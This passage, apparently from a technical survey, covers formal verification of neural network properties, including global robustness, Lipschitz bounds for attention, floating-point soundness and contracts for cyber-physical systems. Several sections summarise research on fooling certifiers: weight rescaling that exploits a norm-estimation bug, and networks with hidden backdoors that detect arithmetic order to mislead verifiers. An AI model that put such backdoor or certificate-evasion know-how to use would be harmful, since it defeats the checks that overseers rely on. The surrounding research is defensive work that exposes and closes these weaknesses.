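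This contract is more flexible than a fixed box because its limits move with the input, but it has the same weakness as two separately relaxed copies of a network. Suppose l(x) = x and r(x) = x + 1, and the output layer returns its input unchanged. If both runs receive the input 0, the real network gives the same output twice, but the contract allows an output of 1 in the first run and 0 in the second.

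So the limits must be very close together. A proof that close inputs give outputs at most ε apart must also cover two equal inputs, so the gap between the limits can't change the output by more than ε. For monotonicity, the output must not fall at all between equal inputs, so the gap must be zero (up to the solver's tolerance). The complex network then has no effect on the output, and the prediction comes only from the simple model l.

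Francobaldi and colleagues tested monotonicity on nine synthetic functions of the form x + α sin(ωx). All nine rise overall, but eight also dip in places. The search found no remaining violation in any of the nine trained models.

For robustness, they trained networks to recognise the digit zero in MNIST images, with limits given by linear models. The table compares them with CROWN-IBP, a method that trains a network to be robust around each training image. "Certified" is the share of images that the network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under any change up to the given size:

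| Largest change per pixel | SMiLE, clean | SMiLE, certified | CROWN-IBP, clean | CROWN-IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 97.6% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 97.9% | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 90.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

SMiLE's guarantee is global, so certifying a new image only requires checking that its score is more than ε away from the decision threshold. Classifying and certifying 1,000 images took 0.03 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for CROWN-IBP. But the certified accuracy at the largest radius is not impressive, because a classifier that always answers "not zero" would be perfectly robust and right on about 90% of MNIST images. The tight limits may partly explain the weak result, since they let the deep network correct a linear model only slightly.

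SMiLE did better on fairness, which here means that changing a person's recorded race changes the output by at most ε. On data about reoffending, law school admission and crime rates, it was more accurate than an earlier method called CertiFair, generally at least as fair, and almost as accurate as an unconstrained network. The limits in this test came from small ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Such networks may already predict well from this kind of data, which would explain why clipping the larger network to these limits reduced its accuracy only slightly.

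## What happens when inputs are unbounded?

Local robustness concerns a small region around one reference input, so it doesn't matter how large inputs can be elsewhere. A global claim has to hold on the whole input domain, which may be unbounded. Three problems can arise. The claim may be too strong for any useful classifier to satisfy, the verifier may need bounds that don't exist, or the network may contain operations whose sensitivity grows without limit as the inputs grow. The last two problems come from the unbounded domain, but the first can also occur on a bounded domain such as the unit square.

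### A label that never changes

As the first section explained, a classifier that gives the same label to any two inputs at most ε apart, for some ε > 0, must give all inputs in a box the same label. The same is true on any connected domain, meaning a domain that is a single piece.

To prove this, take any input x and let A be the set of inputs that share its label. Inputs within ε of each other have the same label, so A and its complement are both open. A connected domain can't be split into two non-empty open sets. Since A contains x, its complement is empty.

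The argument fails if the domain has separate pieces more than ε apart, for example one for each value of a categorical feature. Each piece can then have its own label, but the continuous features still can't affect the label within a piece.

### Abstaining near the boundary

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) allow the classifier to abstain. They call it globally robust if, for any two inputs at most ε apart, it gives both the same label or abstains on at least one.

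Their construction builds the familiar margin check into the network, with a separate Lipschitz constant Kᵢ for each score yᵢ. If class j has the largest score, the network abstains unless

yⱼ > yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r for every rival i.

If it does answer, the label can't change within distance r of the input. This makes the network globally robust for ε = 2r. If two inputs both receive a label and are at most 2r apart, their midpoint is within r of each. The original classifier must therefore give the midpoint the same label as each input, so the two inputs have the same label.

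In the small network from the first section, s₀ has constant 2 and s₁ has constant 4 on the whole plane when we measure distance between inputs by the largest coordinate change. With r = 0.1, the network answers only where the margin exceeds 0.6. It answers at (0.3, 0.4), where the margin is 0.8, and abstains at both (0.74, 0.74) and (0.76, 0.76), which it labeled differently before it could abstain. No two inputs within 0.2 of each other receive different labels anywhere on the plane.

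A network that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so we also need to measure how often a network answers correctly. On CIFAR-10 with r = 36/255 in Euclidean distance, Leino and colleagues' network classified 77.0% of the test images correctly when it couldn't abstain and 58.4% when it could. Certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds. The newer networks with built-in limits on change do much better, classifying up to 81.7% correctly at the same radius.

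One might expect a single constant for the whole domain to be much worse than a separate local constant at each image. Leino and colleagues prove that it need not be. Suppose some classifier is robust with radius r at each of finitely many points. Points with different labels must then be more than 2r apart. For two classes, we can define

g(x) = ½ (distance from x to the nearest negative point − distance from x to the nearest positive point).

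This function has constant 1 everywhere, is above r at every positive point and is below −r at every negative one, so its global constant certifies all the points. (This g is a little simpler than the function in their proof.) Training may not find such a function, but some training methods can get much closer than ordinary training does. The product of layer norms was 15.8 for their CIFAR-10 network, whose true constant is at least 11.0, and over ten million for an ordinary network.

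### Robustness only where the network is confident

The other way to make the claim satisfiable is to exempt inputs on which the network is unsure. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, define confidence with the softmax function, which turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

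The network's confidence at an input is the largest pᵢ. The property requires two close inputs to receive the same label whenever the confidence at at least one of them is above a threshold κ.

For two classes, confidence above κ means that the margin exceeds log(κ/(1 − κ)), so a confidence of 0.75 corresponds to a margin of log 3, or about 1.1. In the small network, the gap between the scores has constant 4 on the whole plane. If each input changes by at most 0.1, the gap changes by at most 0.4, which corresponds to a confidence of just under 0.6. The small network therefore has the property for κ = 0.6 on the whole plane.

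#### Checking the property with two copies

Athavale and colleagues place two copies of the network side by side and add a softmax layer to each. They use the verifier Marabou to check, separately for each class i, whether two close inputs exist such that the first receives label i with confidence above κ and the second receives another label.

Marabou can't handle the exponentials in softmax, so they replace it with an approximation. Let m be the largest score among the rivals of class i. The confidence in class i is lowest when all n − 1 rivals have the score m, and highest when only one does and the others are far below. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), this gives

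σ(zᵢ − m − log(n − 1)) ≤ pᵢ ≤ σ(zᵢ − m).

The paper prints a plus sign before log(n − 1), but its error calculation uses the correct minus sign. The paper approximates σ itself with 35 straight segments.

For two classes the bounds coincide, so only the small error from the segments remains. For three, the bounds can be 0.17 apart. If the leading score is 0.35 above the best rival, for example, the confidence can be anywhere between 0.41 and 0.59, depending on the third score. In general the largest gap is

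(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)².

Certifying a threshold κ requires running the check at κ minus this error. For ten classes the error is 0.5, so certifying even κ = 0.99 would mean running the check at 0.49, but the soundness theorem only covers values above 0.5. Athavale and colleagues therefore limit the method to networks with two to five outputs.

#### Results

They tested four networks with up to 50 neurons:

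| Data set | Classes | Accuracy | Proved robust for confidence above |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2 | 71% | 0.75 |
| Adult (incomes) | 2 | 77% | 0.5 |
| Law School | 2 | 94% | 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 3 | 74% | 0.5 |

On German Credit, Marabou found counterexamples for thresholds below 0.7. The proofs for the other three networks took at most 50 seconds each.

The results for Adult and Law School are less impressive than they look. With two classes, the confidence is never below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 exempts only exact ties. If the proofs really extend down to 0.5, the constant-classifier argument applies, and the continuous features never change the label unless exact ties fill a whole strip between two labels. The accuracies are consistent with this. About three quarters of the people in the Adult data earn at most $50,000, so always giving that answer would be almost as accurate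 as the network.

Athavale and colleagues also checked whether changing a person's recorded ethnicity could change the COMPAS network's label. They proved that it can't when the confidence is above 0.999, and found a counterexample with a confidence of 0.969. The proof took almost three hours. The approximation of softmax leaves the range between these two values undecided.

The property doesn't cover pairs of inputs that both have low confidence, so a network that is never confident satisfies it trivially. Rescaling the scores also changes confidence without changing any labels. For example, dividing both scores of the small network by 10 lowers its confidence at (0.3, 0.4) from 0.69 to 0.52. Athavale and colleagues reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and that correcting this is a separate field of research. But a threshold still means little without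 knowing how many real inputs have confidence above it. Rescaling doesn't cause this problem for the abstaining network, because dividing its scores also divides their Lipschitz constants.

### Bounds that survive an infinite domain

A verifier may be unable to start on a global claim, even when the claim is true. Boetius and Leue, for example, assume only that a verifier accepts bounded boxes of inputs. This is enough for images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, but not for a claim about the whole plane.

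A single ReLU shows what goes wrong. Let its input lie between −a and a in each of two runs, and let the two inputs differ by at most 0.1. The triangle relaxation allows outputs up to (v + a)/2 at input v. One run can therefore have input 0 and output 0, while the other has input 0.1 and output a/2 + 0.05. A bound on the difference between the runs doesn't depend on a, because a ReLU never increases a difference:

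| Range of the input | Limit from two triangles | Limit from the difference bound |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| −10 to 10 | 5.05 | 0.1 |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 500.05 | 0.1 |
| Unlimited | None | 0.1 |

Difference bounds can also be chained layer by layer on an infinite domain. If each input to the small network changes by at most 0.1, the chained bounds limit the change in s₀ to 0.4 and in s₁ to 0.6 on the whole plane. These limits are looser than the true ones of 0.2 and 0.4, but two short contracts are enough to prove them.

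An infinite domain removes the information about which neurons are always on or always off. For example, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) is always on over the unit square, and the proof that s₁ is monotone in x₁ used this fact. Over the whole plane, h₁ can be off, and s₁ is no longer monotone in x₁.

Clipping each input to a fixed range before it enters the network is a simple way to avoid infinite ranges. Clipping never increases the distance between two inputs and never reverses their order. So, by the chaining rule, if the original network is proved globally robust or monotone on the box defined by these ranges, the clipped network has the same property on all inputs. Clipping takes only a few ReLUs, but it changes what the network computes outside the box.

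### Products and attention

Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but some other networks don't, because they multiply values that both depend on the input. The simplest case is x². If x changes by e, the output changes by

(x + e)² − x² = 2xe + e².

For e = 0.1, this is 0.21 at x = 1 and 200.01 at x = 1,000. No single constant works for all x.

Attention layers contain such products. They are the central component of transformers, the networks behind most current language models. An attention layer receives a sequence of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ. For each position i, it outputs a weighted average of the tokens, multiplied by a learned matrix V. The weight of token j is proportional to e^(xᵢᵀAxⱼ), where A is another learned matrix, so the exponent is a product of two tokens.

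Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that such a layer has no finite constant. We can see why with three tokens that are single numbers, 0, 100 and −100, and A = V = 1. The first token gives all three equal weight, so its output is their average, 0. If it rises to 0.01, the weights become proportional to about 1, e and 1/e, and its output rises to

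100(e − 1/e)/(1 + e + 1/e) ≈ 57.5.

A change of 0.01 has become a change of 57.5. With 1,000 and −1,000, a change of 0.001 would become a change of 575. In general, if a token is zero, the rate at which its output changes grows with the variance of all the tokens, and that variance has no limit. Kim and colleagues show that adding biases doesn't solve the problem.

Their alternative, L2 attention, makes the weights depend on the squared distance between tokens instead of the tokens' product. In the example, the first token would give itself a weight of 1 and each of the other two tokens a weight proportional to e^(−10,000), so distant tokens would have almost no influence. To guarantee a finite constant, the layer must also use the same matrix for both tokens it compares.

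The change has little effect on accuracy. In a test where models predicted text character by character and were trained with a fixed learning rate, the best ordinary transformer had 8 layers and an error of 1.017. With L2 attention, the best error was 1.008, with 12 layers. Scaling each attention layer to have a constant below 1 raised the best error to 1.029, with 16 layers.

#### Limits for bounded tokens

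If we know that no token is longer than R, ordinary attention also has a finite constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that in Euclidean distance it is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. For three tokens with ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, this is 6.9 if R = 1 but about 62,000 if R = 100.

A contract for an attention layer therefore has to limit both the size of the tokens in each run and the difference between the runs. Such contracts can also be chained. For squaring, the contract is that if |x| ≤ R in both runs and the runs differ by at most d, the outputs are at most R² and differ by at most 2Rd. Starting from R = 2, three squarings multiply the difference by at most 4, 8 and 32, or 1,024 in total. No smaller constant would work, because the slope of x⁸ at 2 is 1,024. But the constant can grow quickly when the size limit grows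 from layer to layer.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the lack of a global constant hardly matters in practice, because a transformer's input space is finite and therefore bounded. This guarantees that a constant exists, but a certificate needs a small one. Kim and colleagues had already warned that knowing the constant is finite doesn't help if it may be huge.

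### What normalisation layers change

Most transformers have layers that keep tokens bounded. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and divides by √(variance + c), where c is a small constant, before applying learned scales and shifts. The result's length is limited however large the original token was. Castin and colleagues point out that the inputs to attention therefore stay within a radius R that depends only on the normalisation layer's parameters.

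But dividing by a small number magnifies differences. For a token with two coordinates, t and −t, the mean is 0 and the variance is t², so normalisation turns the first coordinate into t/√(t² + c). With c = 0, this jumps from −1 to 1 as t crosses zero, so normalisation has no finite constant. With c = 0.00001, a common choice, the slope at zero is 1/√c, or about 316.

So a transformer with normalisation before each attention layer and c > 0 has a finite constant, but the product of its layer constants can be too large to be useful. With 12 blocks and two normalisation layers per block, the normalisation layers alone contribute a factor of about 10⁶⁰. This factor would be much smaller if the contracts could guarantee that no token's variance comes close to zero, but that would have to be proved at every normalisation layer.

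### What recent transformers can certify

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed normalisation and instead limited the weights throughout training. They also replaced the usual x + block(x), which can double a difference even if the block has constant 1, with a weighted average of x and block(x). To compute the final constant, they bounded the size of the tokens at every layer, then used these bounds to limit the change, much as in the squaring example.

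A small model trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a constant below 2. The results for a model with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text, were less encouraging:

| Upper bound on the constant | Share of next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary model) | 39.4% |

The model in the third row also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. A certified radius is proportional to the margin divided by the constant, so a constant of 10²⁶⁴ certifies practically nothing. The true constant may be far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case, which a certificate must still cover.

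An earlier design, LipsFormer, replaces every component of the transformer that lacks a finite constant. For example, its normalisation subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the spread. In Newhouse and colleagues' comparison, LipsFormer had a bound of 10¹³⁰ and an accuracy of 30.1%.

Research on image classifiers has made no more progress. Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control. In their 2026 review, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

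Another approach adds random noise inside the network and derives a certificate from how much the noise hides a small change in the input. This works only if the layers before the noise can't amplify the change too much. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that noise added after an attention block yielded no certificate. The network learned to compensate for the noise during training, and accuracy stayed the same at every noise level. Noise added earlier, right after the layer that turns image patches into tokens, behaved as the theory predicts.

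### Longer sequences and repeated steps

The bound for attention also grows with the number of tokens n, roughly as √n. Castin and colleagues prove that, for realistic lengths, the worst case does grow this fast. On real text of up to 100 tokens, the sensitivity of BERT's attention layer grew more slowly, at about n^(1/4), so it roughly doubled when the text was 16 times as long. In the trained GPT-2 model, sensitivity sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer texts also had larger token vectors.

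There is a bound that doesn't depend on length, but it grows exponentially with the square of the token size:

‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) e^(2‖A‖R²).

For ‖V‖ = 1 and ‖A‖R² = 1, the exponential bound is about 30, which is smaller than the other bound for sequences longer than 58 tokens. In trained BERT and GPT-2 models, Castin and colleagues estimate a quantity closely related to ‖A‖R² at 100 to 1,000, which suggests that the exponential bound is useless for these models.

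Recurrent networks have a similar problem with time. They apply the same block at every step to their previous state and the next input. Suppose the block multiplies a difference in the state by at most L, and each new input adds at most ε. After T steps, two runs differ by at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

If L = 0.9, the bound never exceeds 10ε, so one contract covers any number of steps. If L = 1.1, the bound reaches about 138,000ε after 100 steps. An order contract doesn't weaken with time, because if one step preserves the order between two runs, so does any number of steps.

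### Confidence far from the data

ReLU networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, but a robustness proof on an infinite domain can still be misleading. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 1 as inputs move away from the origin in almost any direction.

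A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) on each. A ray from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on each score changes at a constant rate. If one score rises faster than all the others, its lead grows without limit and the confidence approaches 1. The theorem assumes that no two scores have identical slopes in any region. Hein and colleagues expect this to hold for almost any normally trained network.

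At (10, 10), the small network's scores are 20.5 and 39, so it gives label 1 with a confidence of about 0.99999999. The gap between the scores has Lipschitz constant 4, so the label provably stays the same if each coordinate changes by less than 4.6. But if x₁ is negative and larger in absolute value than x₂, both hidden neurons are off and the scores are 0.5 and −1, so the confidence stays at 0.82 however far the input is from the origin.

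If all the training data came from the unit square, none of it supports the label at (10, 10). Yet the network satisfies both repaired versions of global robustness there. The margin is large, so the network doesn't abstain, and it counts as confident. Hein and colleagues add that dividing the scores by a constant doesn't help, since the gap between them still grows without limit.

A radial basis function network, by contrast, scores an input by how close it is to stored training points. Far from all of these points, every score is close to zero, so the network gives each class about the same confidence. For ReLU image classifiers, Hein and colleagues propose training on noise images and on the most confidently classified images near them, with a penalty for high confidence. This made the networks less confident on noise and unrelated images, but it doesn't guarantee low confidence on every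 such image.

Clipping the inputs to the range of the training data stops the confidence from growing. The small network would then treat (10, 10) as (1, 1), where its confidence is only 0.62, but no training example near (10, 10) would support its answer.

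## Can such proofs be machine-checked and used in larger systems?

The programs that produce robustness certificates can have bugs. Most certificates also describe an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation. Machine-checked proofs can address both problems, and contracts help to organise these proofs. Engineers also use contracts for larger systems, such as cars or medical devices, in which a whole network is one component.

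### A certifier with proved contracts

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to fool the program that Leino and colleagues had released with their abstaining networks:

- The program estimates the spectral norm of a weight matrix by multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose, rescaling the result to length 1 and repeating. To avoid dividing by zero, it first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length, which makes the estimate too small when the weights are tiny.
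- If all the scores are equal, the program certifies the label at every radius, although the input lies exactly on a decision boundary.
- For extremely small weights, the computed Lipschitz constants round to zero, and the program then certifies everything.

To exploit the first bug, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the scores essentially unchanged. The program reported that the network was correct and robust on 98.42% of the test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified images, the researchers found a change within that radius that altered the label.

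They then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a language in which each procedure has a precondition and a postcondition. Dafny accepts a procedure only if it can prove that the precondition guarantees the postcondition. These contracts are the Hoare triples from the first section, applied to the certifier's code instead of the network's layers:

| Procedure | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
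| Square root of x | x is not negative | The result is at least √x |
| Norm of a matrix | None | The result is at least the spectral norm |
| Limit for two scores | The given numbers are at least the layers' spectral norms | The gap between the scores never changes by more than the result times the input distance |
| Certify | None | If the answer is yes and the limits it received are valid, no input within ε has a different label |

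The third procedure relies on the chaining rule. It starts with the last layer and moves towards the input, multiplying its result by each layer's norm in turn. Dafny has to prove that the result after each step is a valid Lipschitz bound for the layers covered so far. This one proof therefore covers the composition of Lipschitz contracts for every network the certifier accepts.

The norm procedure uses Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above, so stopping early gives a looser but still valid bound. It relies on the fact that the spectral norm of MᵀM is the square of that of M, and that no spectral norm exceeds the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the small network, the output weight matrix M has rows (1, 1) and (2, −1), and its Frobenius norm is √7, or about 2.646. The entries of MᵀM are 5, −1, −1 and 2, with a Frobenius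 norm of √31, so the spectral norm of M is at most the square root of √31, or about 2.360. Another round lowers the bound to 2.306, and the true value is about 2.303.

The proof takes these two facts and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as axioms, and users also have to trust Dafny. These risks are small. A greater risk is that the certifier defines a network using exact real numbers.

On three image data sets, the share of images certified by the proved certifier was at most 0.3 percentage points lower than with the unproved one. Certifying one output took about 8 milliseconds, but computing the norms took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which limits its use on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 36% at a radius of 0.141, less than half of LipNeXt's.

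### Exact proofs about networks that round

The common 32-bit format, float32, stores numbers with 24 significant binary digits. In this format 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 instead of 1. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives the correct answer. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that such errors can invalidate verifiers' results.

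Many verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but this guarantees their bounds only for the network computed in exact arithmetic. For example, a verifier that applies interval propagation to the sum above in the second order gets the interval from 1 to 1, which contains the exact value. If the deployed network adds the numbers in the first order, it outputs 0, which is outside the interval. Parallel hardware may also change the order from one run to the next.

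Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this effect to build networks with hidden backdoors. These networks detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in the environment the attacker chose. The backdoors misled every verifier tested.

The Dafny certifier has the same weakness, as Murray (2026), one of its developers, showed in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Murray first searched for false certificates on the three original networks. They exist, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, a search over ordinary images with 256 brightness steps found none.

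Murray then modified the MNIST network by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But neighbouring float32 numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the small values that determine the label lose most of their precision. The modified network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found another image within that radius that the deployed network labelled differently, so those certificates were false. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10.

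#### A contract between the exact and the rounded run

A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve this problem, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost equal. Murray instead bounds the difference between the exact run and the rounded run on the same input. The bounds pass from layer to layer as a relational contract with two numbers, a limit r on the length of the exact values and a limit D on the rounding error. For a ReLU layer with weights W and biases b, the new limits are

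r′ = ‖W‖r + ‖b‖,  D′ = αD + β.

Here α is slightly larger than the spectral norm ‖W‖, and β is the new rounding error, which grows with r. Before using each pair of limits, the method checks that no number in the layer can become too large for the format.

To get from the rounded margin at x to the rounded margin at a nearby x′, the proof has to switch to exact arithmetic at x and back to rounded arithmetic at x′. The margin must therefore exceed

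Lε + E₁ + E₂,

where L is the exact network's Lipschitz constant for the gap, E₁ bounds the rounding error in the gap at x, and E₂ bounds it anywhere within ε of x. The bound holds for any order of addition, which removes one of the weaknesses that Szász and colleagues exploited, although the machine-checked version covers only one order.

The new method rejects all the false certificates that Murray had found. The table shows how much certified accuracy it costs on ordinary networks. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and used the measurements to tighten the bounds. HIGGS is a particle physics data set:

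| Data set | Radius | Exact arithmetic | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |

CIFAR-10 is affected most because the rounding bound grows with the norm of the input, which for CIFAR-10 is about 207 times the radius. On a handwriting task where this ratio is 35, the share of images certified for a network with the same architecture fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 27.2 on CIFAR-10. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified no images.

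Murray's method also computes the matrix norms in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proved bound on the rounding error. This takes 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network instead of many hours. The theorem prover Rocq has checked the theory of rounding, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Nobody has yet combined this theory with the other certifier's proved code, which assumes that networks compute without rounding error.

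### Proofs that a second program can check

Proving a Lipschitz certifier correct is feasible because its check needs little code. Verifiers that use branch and bound are far more complicated, but they can output a proof of each result for a small independent program to check, so the verifier itself need not be proved correct.

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. A proof that no counterexample exists takes more space. Marabou records its case splits as a tree in which every branch must end in a contradiction. In the earlier example f(x) = 2max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), a negative slope would require x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1. The checker only has to combine these inequalities into 1 ≤ 0. But the tree can be very large, and the verifier must switch off some optimisations to record proofs.

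*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes shortening the proof by dividing it into two parts. The first proves the property for a smaller, abstract network. The second proves that the outputs of the abstract network always include those of the original. Different tools can supply the two parts, and the paper uses Marabou for the first and a program called CORA for the abstraction.

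CORA removes neurons with similar ranges and replaces their contribution to the next layer with an interval. Suppose neuron outputs u and v lie between 0.9 and 1 and between 0.95 and 1.05, respectively, and the next layer computes 3u − v. The abstract network drops both neurons and adds an unknown number between 3 × 0.9 − 1.05 = 1.65 and 3 × 1 − 0.95 = 2.05. If the abstract network is too imprecise to prove the property, the algorithm refines it and tries again.

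This is an interval contract and has the weaknesses described earlier. Elboher and colleagues describe the method as work in progress and leave its evaluation to future work, so it isn't yet known how much shorter the proofs become.

A correct proof may still be about the wrong network, for example if the exported file uses a different convention for padding images. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses this by defining networks inside the theorem prover Lean. The same definition determines how a network runs and what a certificate must prove, and Lean checks certificates from outside tools against it.

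### Robustness contracts for whole components

*Robustness Contracts for Scalable Verification of Neural Network-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Naik and Nuzzo, 2020) treats an entire network as a component with one contract, which states that if the inputs are close in some chosen sense, the outputs are close in another. This can express both local and global robustness. The paper's verification algorithm is sound and complete for a class of these contracts. It combines a logic solver, which chooses between cases, with convex optimisation, which identifies combinations of cases that can't occur.

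Nuzzo (2021), in *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*, gives the rule for composing contracts in general. If the components have assumptions A₁ and A₂ and guarantees G₁ and G₂, the composed contract guarantees both G₁ and G₂. Its assumption is

(A₁ and A₂) or not G₁ or not G₂.

The last two terms allow one component to satisfy the other's assumption. Suppose a camera network guarantees that its distance estimate changes by at most 0.5 metres if the image changes by at most ε, and the braking controller assumes that the estimate changes by at most 1 metre. If the image changes by at most ε, then either the camera network breaks its guarantee, which the second term covers, or the controller's assumption holds. As in the chaining rule, the system therefore only has to assume that the image changes by at most ε.

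A and G are sets of single behaviours, so a contract about two runs has to describe them as one behaviour with twice as many variables. Hypercontracts avoid this by allowing sets of components instead.

Many controllers also work in a loop, where braking changes the next camera image. Limiting the change in a single step is then not enough, because errors can build up over time, as they do in recurrent networks. Nuzzo therefore combines the network's contract with a proof of input-to-state stability, a property of the physical system that ensures bounded disturbances have bounded effects.

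### From a network property to a safe car

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) uses a contract to connect a network verifier to a theorem prover. The verifier proves a property ψ of the controller. The theorem prover then proves that the system is safe with any controller that satisfies ψ. This second proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it stays valid if someone retrains the network and proves ψ again.

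Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network c receives the current reading s and the previous reading s₀, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The property ψ is

if |s| ≤ 3.25 and |s₀| ≤ 3.25, then |c(s, s₀) + 2s − s₀| < 1.25.

The network's output must stay within 1.25 of the simple controller s₀ − 2s. We can check by hand that this keeps the car within 3 units of the middle of the road. Let p be the car's position, v its sideways velocity and w the wind speed, and suppose that |p| < 3 and |p + v + w| < 2.

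1. The new position is p′ = p + v + w′, where w′ is the new wind speed. Since the wind speed changes by at most 1, |p′| < 3.
2. Both sensor readings are therefore within 3.25 of zero, so ψ applies. The new velocity is v′ = v + s₀ − 2s + e, with |e| < 1.25.
3. The readings are s = p′ + a and s₀ = p + b, where a and b are sensor errors of at most 0.25. Substituting them gives p′ + v′ + w′ = b − 2a + e, because p + v + w′ = p′.
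4. This sum is smaller in absolute value than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 2, so both conditions hold again at the next step.

If every value starts at zero, the car stays on the road forever. The proof allows for noisy sensors and needs only a one-run property of the network over two inputs, which current verifiers can check easily. It does not require the network to be robust in the two-run sense.

Vehicle is a language that connects the proofs. The user writes ψ once, and Vehicle translates it into a training penalty, queries for the verifier Marabou and a statement for the theorem prover. Daggitt and colleagues proved the car safe in four provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra). Earlier, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer linked a network verifier to a logic for physical systems, but they still combined the two proofs on paper.

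A harder example is a medical device with a neural controller. Its state changes continuously, following differential equations, so an argument about separate steps is no longer enough. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Rocq that the device stays safe indefinitely, and they believe this is the first such result in a general-purpose theorem prover. Their technique applies to other systems whose deviations from the desired state shrink exponentially.

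The safety proof still depends on the verifier being correct and on the deployed controller matching the verified one. A contract can include a margin for rounding errors. For the car, one could prove ψ with a limit of 1.24 instead of 1.25 and show separately that rounding changes the output by less than 0.01.

### When a component can only be tested

For the car controller, we can write down exactly what the network has to do. This is impossible for a network that estimates distances from camera images, because no formula describes all the images that show a car 20 metres ahead. A verifier can prove that the estimate hardly changes when a given image is altered slightly, but not that the estimate is accurate.

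*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) accepts three kinds of evidence for a component's contract: a formal proof in Lean, an assumption such as a manufacturer's guarantee, or a statistical bound from simulated tests. It combines the evidence and records which evidence each part of the final guarantee depends on.

One example is an automatic braking system with three distance sensors. The radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser is accurate in clear air. The third sensor, a camera with a neural network, has no such guarantee. The system uses the median of the three estimates.

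If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within 1 metre, so is the median of their estimates and the network's, whatever the network outputs. For example, if the true distance is 20 metres and the estimates are 20.4, 19.7 and 55, the median is 20.4. A short proof therefore covers all situations in which both manufacturers' guarantees apply, and only the other situations need testing.

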